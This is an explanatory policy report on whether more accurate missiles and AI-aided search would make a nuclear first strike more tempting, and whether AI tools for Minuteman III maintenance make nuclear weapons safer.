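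## Would more accurate missiles make a first strike more tempting?

A nuclear warhead aimed at a city can miss by several hundred metres and still destroy much of it. Accuracy matters far more for counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons. A country that could destroy nearly all of those weapons in one attack would have less to fear from retaliation, so it might be more tempted to strike first. *Out of the Loop Again* defines strategic stability, in its narrow sense, as the absence of any incentive to attempt such a disarming strike.

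### Accuracy against a silo

Engineers build missile silos to withstand nearby nuclear explosions, so a warhead has to explode very close to a silo to destroy it. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which it can do so. Arms-control analysts usually estimate the chance that one warhead destroys one silo with this formula:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

If the CEP equals the lethal radius, a warhead has a 50% chance of landing close enough to destroy its target. If better guidance halves the CEP, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP rises to 2 and its square to 4, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

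A bigger explosion could achieve the same result, but it would take eight times the explosive yield. Blast spreads out in three dimensions, so doubling the lethal radius takes 2 × 2 × 2 times the energy. By the same rule, a missile ten times as accurate could destroy a silo with a thousandth of the yield, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*.

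The table applies the formula to an imaginary attack on 400 silos.

| Attack | Chance of destroying each silo | Silos expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| One warhead per silo, CEP equal to the lethal radius | 50% | 200 |
| One warhead per silo, CEP halved | 94% | 25 |
| One warhead per silo, CEP halved, 90% of missiles work | 84% | 62 |
| Two warheads per silo, CEP halved, 90% of missiles work | 98% | 10 |

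Once missiles are this accurate, better guidance adds little. With one warhead per silo, perfect accuracy would reduce the number of surviving silos only from 62 to 40, because one missile in ten would still fail. Machine learning would probably fall well short of perfect accuracy. In the earlier example of guidance errors, using a learned model to remove all of the gravity error reduced the total error by only about 4%. If each warhead initially had a 50% chance of destroying its silo, that improvement would leave about 189 of 400 silos intact instead of 200.

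The formula also leaves a lot out. It treats the lethal radius as a known number, but an attacker can only estimate how strong an enemy's silos are. It assumes that misses scatter evenly around each silo, but a mistake in the gravity model could push every warhead off in the same direction. When two warheads attack one silo, the explosion of the first might destroy or deflect the second. Above all, the formula assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

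### The argument that arsenals have become vulnerable

States have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them against blast, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining hardening and hiding. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of the article, gives their estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If the lethal radius stayed the same, the formula implies that the CEP shrank about fivefold. Arsenals have also become much smaller since the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets to destroy.

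Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, describe a similar trend but attribute it to a new fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. They argue that the fuze roughly tripled the killing power of America's ballistic missiles without making them more accurate. They estimate that all American submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets by 2017, up from about 20% a decade earlier. They quote a description of a related fuze from the 1980s as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence", although that fuze almost certainly followed written rules. Neither account of the improvement depends on modern machine learning.

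Lieber and Press want the United States to strengthen its counterforce weapons and avoid further nuclear cuts. They think these weapons could deter an opponent from escalating a conventional war and would limit the damage if nuclear war came anyway. Kristensen and colleagues, by contrast, think Russia will respond by keeping its forces at even higher readiness. Lieber and Press accept that arms races and dangerous deployments are a risk, but they expect an arms race whatever the United States does, because conventional forces need the same sensors and precise weapons.

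Greater accuracy could also make leaders more willing to consider an attack, because smaller warheads could destroy the same targets while killing fewer people. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attack on American missile silos with current warheads might kill between one and seven million people, mostly through fallout. Warheads with a thousandth of the yield might kill 10,000 to 40,000, but they would need to be accurate to within a few metres. Fetter and Sankaran think new quantum sensors might eventually make this possible. An attack that also hit bomber bases and buried command posts would still kill several million people.

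### Why an attacker could not be sure

If ten of 400 silos survived, their missiles could still destroy ten cities. In the last row of the table, the chance of destroying all 400 silos is only about one in 20,000, assuming each warhead's result is independent of the others. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that some scholars argue even a vulnerable arsenal is a strong deterrent, because a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

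This is a convincing reason not to start a nuclear war in peacetime. It is weaker in a crisis, when a leader might believe the other side is about to attack. The choice would then seem to be between ten incoming missiles and 400, rather than between ten and none. Better counterforce weapons are therefore most tempting to someone who already thinks war is unavoidable, and a false alarm could create that belief.

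An attacker would also have to destroy the weapons that are not in silos. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 400 missiles in silos and 100 hidden on submarines and trucks. After the two-warhead attack, about 10 silo missiles and all 100 hidden ones would remain. Perfect guidance and reliability would eliminate at most those 10, while finding and destroying half of the hidden missiles would eliminate 50. A country that already has accurate missiles would now gain more from getting better at finding hidden weapons than from improving its accuracy further.

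A serious objection to this conclusion is that in peacetime most "hidden" weapons are in known places, with mobile launchers in their garrisons and many submarines in port. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attacker would therefore have to find only a handful of submarines, and that the main problem would be destroying everything else before anyone could retaliate. The post suggests that AI could make this feasible by the mid-2030s, because it could speed up weapons research and make large space systems much cheaper.

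The point about peacetime locations is correct, but the rest of the plan is speculative. It needs missile defences that could stop any weapons that survived the strike, including about 100,000 interceptors in space. AI might design those quickly, but someone would still have to build, launch and test them, and according to the post, the need for experiments would eventually limit the speed of research. A country that saw this coming could send more submarines to sea. A leader also has the least reason to risk a surprise attack in peacetime.

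### Does AI help seekers or hiders?

The argument that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find starts with better sensors. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press say the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say they have both over land only about 30% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud.

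Radar satellites have also become much cheaper. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 satellites able to track mobile launchers would cost at least $66 billion to build and operate for 20 years. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each one covers far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface continuously. People could not examine that many images, so finding launchers in them would require machine learning. In 2018, a Reuters report in The Japan Times described secret American research on using AI to spot launch preparations and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

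People searching for launchers then face the same problem as missile-warning crews, because what they are looking for is very rare. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher.

Unfamiliar images make this worse. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% success. Image recognition has improved since that test, which Defense One reported in 2021. But a country can save some of its decoys and camouflage for wartime, so even a much better model would encounter objects that weren't in its training data.

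Countries can also make their weapons look ordinary. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like a common lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think no satellite image could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. AI could help countries hide weapons as well as find them, for instance by generating fake radio traffic for decoys.

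Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. At 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was found by the end of a thirty-minute flight. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying it by hitting everywhere it might be could take up to a dozen warheads if it had to stay on one road, and several dozen if it could leave the road. Updating a missile's target in flight would be more efficient, but the United States has avoided this on its nuclear missiles for fear that an enemy would interfere.

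Submarines are even harder to find. American ones can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russian targets. Even with a sensor that could detect a submarine 5 km away, searching that area once a day would take about 10,000 drones flying continuously. Machine learning might pick out fainter signals, but the area to search would be just as large. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think that American submarines have become vulnerable.

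Submarines can be vulnerable, though. Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Submarines are much easier to find if they are noisy or have to pass through a narrow strait to reach the open sea.

Seekers gain more from AI against a small arsenal than a large one. North Korea has few launchers and a small territory to hide them in, while Russia and China have more land, more weapons and better means of deception. Overall, seekers have the harder task, since they must find nearly everything at about the same time, while hiders succeed if even a few weapons survive. For large nuclear powers, AI will probably reduce the hiders' advantage without reversing it. But the best search programs are secret, so hiders have to guess how capable those programs are.

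### What Chinese researchers fear

China's military researchers seem to be guessing pessimistically. Chris Buckley found widespread concern in the *New York Times* review of Chinese studies that AI could help American forces detect, track and destroy China's missiles faster. Stanciuc explains that China relies on a second strike. But it has only about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed.

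Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China sees AI making it much harder for Chinese missiles to survive. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) also reports Brown's warning that the United States might become able to strike the missiles as soon as it detected them moving. Moving them would then endanger them instead of protecting them.

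The studies are stronger evidence of fear than of American ability. As Noude notes, the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, particularly mobile or concealed ones. Military researchers also have some incentive to emphasise threats, because threats attract funding. Still, a cautious planner in Beijing has to consider what American AI might be able to do in ten years, since silos and submarines take a long time to build.

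China's new silos protect its missiles mainly through their number. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and about 100 of them hold missiles, according to a Pentagon report described by Kimball. An attacker who did not know which silos were full would have to target all of them. At two warheads each, that would take about 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

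Submarines are easier to hide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2 missile from a submarine to a distance of more than 7,200 km, in the first test of the missile's full range. From waters near China, the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. A longer range gives a submarine more places to hide, and could let it stay near home instead of passing through straits that an opponent watches.

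Chinese analysts also expect their country to respond with more mobile missiles that are better at getting past defences, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Noude adds that the fear could make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

The third answer is faster warning, which could let China launch its silo missiles before an attack lands. The Pentagon report says China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, which suggests it could fire many silo missiles rapidly. China's submarines and mobile launchers might survive an attack, so Al Bayan overstates the problem in describing China's choice as launching on warning or risking the loss of its whole arsenal. But fast warning still appeals to a country that doubts these forces will survive.

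Researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data. Al Bayan reports that they worry this could push commanders into disastrous decisions in a crisis.

### How fear makes false alarms more dangerous

An opponent's accuracy can affect how a country responds to an alarm. Suppose a country has 400 silo missiles and expects to lose 200 of them if it waits out an attack. If its leader thinks launching on a false alarm would be 15 times as bad as losing those 200 missiles, launching makes sense to the leader only if the alarm is at least 94% likely to be real (15 ÷ 16).

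If the opponent halves its CEP, waiting would mean losing 375 missiles instead of 200. A leader who valued every missile equally would consider a mistaken launch only eight times as bad as that loss, and the threshold for launching would fall to 89% (8 ÷ 9). In the earlier crisis example, an alarm had a 91% chance of being real, so the leader would have waited before the opponent's missiles improved but would launch afterwards. False alarms would be more likely to start a war, even though the warning system would be no less reliable.

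Real leaders do not decide with a formula, and many would never launch on warning alone, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI that finds hidden weapons would have a similar effect, because states that fear losing their forces move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Kristensen and colleagues were especially worried about Russia, which in 2017 had no working infrared warning satellites and would have had 15 minutes of warning or less.

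Launching on warning makes a first strike less tempting, since even perfectly accurate warheads would hit empty silos. A state that adopts this policy accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for a lower risk of deliberate attack. That may be reasonable if it has no other weapons that would survive a first strike, but it is a bad trade if its submarines could retaliate anyway.

New weapons can also make dual phenomenology harder to maintain. A hypersonic glide vehicle flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radar detects it later. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that, for a Russian attack on an American missile base, a president who waited for radar confirmation would have 2 minutes left to decide instead of 14. They suggest that the United States might then accept confirmation from a second set of infrared satellites, which would watch the glide vehicle itself. Two sets of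 infrared satellites would probably be less independent of each other than infrared satellites and radar are. Russia would need hundreds of these vehicles to threaten most American silos, so the United States does not need to relax its rules now.

American fears can contribute to the same cycle. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from a research centre at one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, says some US officials assume that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and wants an arsenal as large as that of the United States. It describes both as possible but not necessarily the most likely outcomes. If American planners respond to the worst case by adding counterforce weapons, Chinese planners will have more reason to launch early.

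## Does automating nuclear maintenance make weapons safer?

A nuclear missile has to work whenever a leader orders its launch, and must never explode, leak or go missing at any other time. Maintenance serves both aims, but they can conflict, because technicians who open a silo to make a missile more reliable also risk an accident.

"AI in nuclear maintenance" can mean three jobs with different risks. Software can search and summarise records to show a technician what earlier crews did to a missile. It can predict failures to help a planner choose which part to check next. It can also act on the weapon, for instance by controlling a repair robot. A person sees a bad summary or forecast before it affects the missile, but a bad action affects the missile directly. The known American projects for missile upkeep all use software to search records or predict failures.

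### How predictive maintenance works

Most maintenance is either reactive or preventive, as GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) explains. Reactive maintenance means replacing a tyre after it bursts, while preventive maintenance means replacing it every three years whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses data on this tyre and earlier ones to replace it shortly before it would fail. For a pump, the process might look like this:

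1. Sensors and technicians record the pump's condition, such as its temperature, vibration and power use.
2. Engineers match the records of earlier pumps with the dates on which they failed.
3. The engineers write a rule, or train a model, to recognise the signs that came before those failures.
4. The software estimates how likely each pump is to fail in the next few months.
5. A planner decides whether to act, and a technician inspects or replaces the pump.
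6. The technician records the state of the old pump, and engineers use that record to correct the software.

The last step is easy to neglect, but without it nobody knows whether the forecast was right.

One airline claims that more than 95% of its software's prompts are valid, according to GAO. Even so, the aviation industry has not widely adopted predictive maintenance, Teubert and Pohya write in *An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance in Aviation*.

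The American armed forces have moved slowly too. The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services were running trials but did not regularly use forecasts to decide when to replace parts, and generally did not measure whether the forecasts helped. The Cipher Brief reports that an Army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of labour on its trucks by adjusting the timing of tasks such as oil changes, but that a Navy ship's crew ignored the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong.

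GAO's review did not cover missiles, so none of these examples involved them. The Navy's rules on predictive maintenance for ships allow exceptions for ballistic missile systems.

### Why missiles are harder

Predicting failures is most likely to work for some of the equipment around a silo missile, such as pumps and power supplies, which runs constantly and produces useful data. The missile itself may stand on alert for decades and fly at most once, while an airliner can land several times a day with new data on its engines. Engineers can't be certain how a particular rocket motor will burn unless they fire it.

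Failures are also rare. General Stephen Davis (2026), who heads Global Strike Command, the US Air Force's bomber and ICBM command, told senators in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that the Minuteman III has a 98% mission-capable rate. If that rate applies to the 400 deployed missiles, about eight are out of action at any time. A model therefore has few failures to learn from, and better software can add little readiness. Software could do more good by keeping the rate from falling as the missiles age.

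Preventive maintenance also hides failures. If technicians replace every copy of a part after ten years, nobody learns whether it would have lasted eleven years or thirty. Davis reports that suppliers are disappearing and components are becoming obsolete, so engineers have to find substitutes, and an old part's history may be a poor guide to how its replacement will perform. Some jobs have no history. In August 2026, a squadron in North Dakota refurbished the system that suspends a missile in its silo, a repair that Minot Daily News' *Squadron refurbishes Minot AFB missile suspension system* (2026) calls the first of its kind.

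When failures are rare, a model that predicts them produces many false predictions, just as rare attacks lead to false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 missiles each contain a certain part and that two of these parts will fail within a year. A model that flagged 90% of the failing parts and 5% of the healthy ones would flag about 22 parts, fewer than two of which would be failing. Crews would have to check about 12 parts for each failure they found. That might be worthwhile if they could test the part in place, but much less so if they had to take the missile off alert and use up a scarce spare.

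### The Minuteman III request

The Air Force has trouble finding its own data, a more basic problem than prediction. On 24 July 2026 it published a request for information about an AI agent (software that can carry out multi-step tasks) for the Minuteman III program. The program keeps its data in "approximately 60 disparate and disconnected systems", including local hard drives, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment*. Staff spend many hours compiling this data for tasks such as judging when a part needs replacing.

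The Air Force wants a single interface that can draw on all these sources, including design drawings and maintenance data, and display the results in "near-real time". It also wants the software to reduce manual compilation by an amount it will negotiate with the contractor. Breaking Defense mentions no matching target for accuracy, which matters more because a wrong answer is worse for an airman than an hour's delay.

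Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed "due to a range of challenges". A language model may handle inconsistent formats better than older software, but it cannot supply records that nobody kept. If two drawings conflict, someone may still have to go to the silo to see which one matches the missile.

The initial phase would cover sensitive but unclassified data, and the Air Force might later add secret data. The notice neither mentions nor explicitly rules out a role for AI in launching or operating missiles. *美国空军正寻找一种AI工具来管理“民兵-3”洲际弹道导弹的维护工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, goes further and states that the project does not involve connecting AI to launch controls.

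The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is also only market research. It promises no contract or funding, and companies had until 8 October to reply.

The Air Force needs to keep the Minuteman III working far longer than planned. The missile entered service in 1970 with an intended life of ten years. In 2021 the Air Force expected its service life to end in 2036, but its replacement, Sentinel, has been delayed. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) puts Sentinel's first flight in March 2028, about four years late, and warns that the Minuteman III may have to serve through 2050.

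The Minuteman program office considers it feasible to extend the missile's life, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Liang (2025), writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that this casts doubt on earlier Air Force statements that no further extension was possible. Officials told GAO that the missile itself is performing well, but they do not know how badly some of the electronics and electrical equipment on the ground will degrade. Davis counts 410 risks from ageing that could affect the system's availability. In May 2026 the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center was also asking companies how to keep the guidance system working until 2050, in its *Minuteman III (MMIII) Guidance Study Data Call*.

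### What other projects have achieved

Global Strike Command had already hired a company, Virtualitics, to predict failures. Its software is meant to recommend which parts to replace on bombers and ICBMs, with "clear written explanations" of the reasons, according to AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs*. It is also supposed to account for spare parts and technicians' schedules. Virtualitics announced a separate award from the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center to use its software on the Minuteman III. Neither the article nor the announcement describes a missile failure that the software predicted, or gives a rate of missed failures.

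Another company, Air (formerly Govini), has a $31 million contract to map the ICBM supply chain and find future gaps. The work will run until June 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, is responsible for warheads. It has even less data, because the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and can do few full-scale experiments. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) sets out the agency's plans. Machine learning could compare measurements of a warhead component with a "digital twin", a computer model of that component, and identify differences that might be defects. Language models trained on classified documents could help investigators find the cause.

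Ahrens and colleagues acknowledge that complex models typically need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, so the laboratories would have to fill gaps in their data with simulations. Until researchers can show that a model is trustworthy, the strategy would keep a person in the process or restrict the AI to validated solutions. The firmest result is that learned models that imitate physics simulations have run up to 1,000 times faster than the originals, with limited loss of accuracy. That is useful for design calculations, but it is not evidence that a model can find a defect in an ageing warhead.

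In a 2026 interview in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who manages the weapons program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said that exploring AI on the lab's classified supercomputer was "something we're just jumping into now". He said AI could use measurements taken during 3D printing to help staff change a part while the printer is still making it. This comes closest to letting software act on a weapon, though it would happen in a factory and people could still make the decision.

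| Project | Job | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III data tool | Search and display records | A request for information, with no contract |
| Air's supply-chain work | Find future shortages of parts | A contract, with no published results |
| Virtualitics software | Predict failures | Contracts, with no published results for missiles |
| NNSA warhead upkeep | Find defects and their causes | A strategy and early research |

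### The wrench at Damascus

On the evening of 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. The socket fell about 80 feet and pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded about eight and a half hours later, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the site's entry gate. Its safety features worked and it lost no radioactive material, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*.

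Predicting part failures would not have helped prevent the 1980 Titan II explosion, because a wrench socket damaged the missile's tank. According to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), the crew had forgotten the proper wrench and used an unauthorised one. Software that made crews scan their tools before starting could have stopped the job, but a paper checklist might have done so too, if the crew had followed it.

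Software for searching records might have reminded planners that the site had already had a toxic leak in 1978, which made four people ill. But that leak was of oxidizer, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, so planners would not have learned from it about the danger of falling tools.

The strongest case for automation comes from the hours after the puncture. Two airmen entered the complex to measure the fuel vapour and got the maximum reading. They had just returned to the surface when the missile exploded, and one of them died of his injuries. A robot or remote sensors could have taken the reading instead. A robot that only took measurements would have made this job safer, even though people usually see robots near a nuclear weapon as the riskiest kind of automation.

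Software could also make maintenance accidents more likely, because a model that raised many false alarms would send crews into silos more often. The airman at Damascus was doing routine work when he dropped a socket. The Minuteman III burns solid fuel, so a falling socket could not cause the same kind of leak, but any work around a missile carries some risk.

### The flight from Minot

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, thinking the missiles carried dummy warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realised the mistake until about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage. Crews had skipped required checks at several stages. Staff at the base's munitions control centre were supposed to compare the load with a database, which would have revealed the problem, but did not.

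Simple software could well have caught this error. A scanner connected to the database could have blocked the missiles' release without relying on anyone to remember the check. Machine learning might have added another safeguard. Each missile had a small window through which crews could see what kind of warhead it carried, and a camera with an image-recognition model could have checked every window.

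An AI assistant could also have made the mistake harder to notice. The plan for which missiles to move had changed, and not everyone knew. An assistant working from the old plan would have marked the load as correct for every crew. People check less when a machine is usually right, so crews who were already skipping inspections would have had another reason to skip them.

The records can also be wrong. In 2006 the United States sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered, and did not discover the mistake until 2008. Admiral Kirkland Donald investigated and found that nobody could establish a complete and valid inventory of these assemblies and related sensitive parts. Software that compares orders with shipping records does not help if someone has recorded the contents of the box incorrectly.

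### Invented records, lost skills and sabotage

A language model that searches 60 sources can invent a record or miss a real one. If staff asked it 100 questions a day and it answered 99.5% of them correctly (hypothetical figures), it would give about 180 wrong answers a year. Staff could catch most invented records if every answer linked to the original document. A missed record is harder to notice, because an answer that leaves out a report of a crack can look complete. To measure how often the tool misses records, testers would need to ask it questions whose answers they already knew.

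Minuteman maintainers are already overburdened, according to GAO, so a tool that saves them hours of searching would help. But technicians who rely on it may gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice its mistakes. The missile program has had trouble keeping its expertise even without AI. Donald found that the ICBM engineering community's exercise of technical authority had deteriorated. A predictive model also depends on skilled technicians because it learns from their descriptions of what went wrong, and it will get worse if those descriptions do.

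Combining the data could help a saboteur, who would otherwise have to break into many separate systems. Someone who altered the recorded age of a part, or tampered with a model's training data, might lead crews to leave weak parts in many missiles. Hruby and Miller recommend rigorous tests against such manipulation before any nuclear use, followed by continuous checks. Giving the tool read-only access to the original systems would also help, since staff could compare its answers with an untouched copy of the data.

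### What safety certification covers

The Air Force requires independent checks of software that could affect the Minuteman III missile's nuclear safety. According to the procurement database HigherGov, the contractor Peraton examines the missile's nuclear-certified and critical software under a contract worth up to $360 million that runs until March 2039. Peraton's analysts verify that the software performs as intended and complies with the Air Force's nuclear safety rules and the Pentagon's standards.

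A search tool or failure predictor with no connection to the missile would probably not need this certification. That makes sense for preventing an accidental launch, because the tool could not send the missile a command. But uncertified software could still affect a certified weapon if it left a step out of a repair procedure and a technician followed its version. One remedy would be to let technicians use the tool to find a procedure but require them to work from the approved document.

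### Confidence and hidden faults

Better maintenance could make a state more confident that its missiles will work. That might reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader could count on the missiles that survived an attack. The same confidence might also make a first strike look slightly more promising, since fewer of the attacker's missiles would fail. Predictive software probably would not change either calculation much for the United States while its missiles remain 98% ready. But that figure measures readiness on the ground, and only flight tests show how well the whole missile works.

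A fault shared by many missiles is a bigger concern. If each of 400 missiles independently has a 2% chance of being broken, eight will be broken on average, and rarely more than 15. If the only danger is instead a 4% chance that a shared fault disables 200 missiles, the average is still eight, but half the force could be lost at once.

AI could cause such a fault if an error in one model led every base to keep the same weak part. It could also reveal one by connecting minor symptoms at silos far apart that looked unremarkable to each local crew. This is a good argument for combining the 60 data sources, because flight tests find shared faults slowly. If a fault affected one missile in ten, the Air Force would need about 29 test flights for a 95% chance of testing an affected missile. At three flights a year, that would take nearly ten years. Since 2020, the Air Force has had permission to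 fly fewer tests to save parts.

An opponent would also value knowing about a shared fault. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of 400 missiles would need 800 warheads, and a stolen list of the eight missiles under repair would save only 16 of them. Learning that half the missiles did not work would be much more useful, and might make an attack more tempting in a crisis. A careful opponent would still have to worry about American submarines and whether the data was genuine. But many unclassified records can together reveal a weakness that no single record does, so the Air Force may need to protect the combined data as secret even in the initial phase.

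### Could repairs look like preparations for war?

If a model found a widespread fault, the Air Force might send crews to hundreds of silos within weeks, and foreign satellites could see the vehicles. An opponent with time to think would probably not be alarmed, because repairs usually take missiles off alert. In a crisis, though, the opponent might worry that the United States was preparing its missiles for use. Software that searches satellite images for unusual activity could add to that worry if it reported a surge in traffic without indicating the reason.

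Public explanations can reduce the danger that rivals mistake maintenance for preparation for war. The Air Force let a local newspaper report on the suspension repair at Minot. A Chinese-language Sputnik article described the Minuteman data tool as a response to Sentinel's delays, intended for logistics and repair. One article is weak evidence of what Russian or Chinese planners think, but it did not present the project as preparation for war. A government planning a large repair campaign could tell its rivals in advance, though it might not want to admit that many of its missiles had a fault.

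### Is maintenance the low-risk place to start?

The usual argument for automating maintenance first is that technicians, unlike warning crews, have time to check the software's results. This argument is strong when the software flags a fault but weaker when it finds none, because a missed fault can go unnoticed for years and may never be discovered if the missile is never launched. A false alarm of a missile attack, by contrast, becomes obvious within about half an hour, when no warheads arrive.

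The risk depends on how people use the software's forecasts. An extra inspection takes time, may use up a spare part, and slightly raises the risk of an accident. But if people cancel an inspection because of a forecast, they remove a step that might have caught the software's mistake. Commanders will have an incentive to cancel inspections because much of the promised saving from predictive maintenance comes from doing less scheduled work.

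Machine learning is safer in maintenance than in early warning if the software only searches records and suggests extra checks. The Air Force would need good evidence that the software rarely misses a failing part before letting it cancel scheduled checks. If a part fails twice a year across the whole force, ten years of records would contain only 20 failures. Even if the software had predicted all 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.
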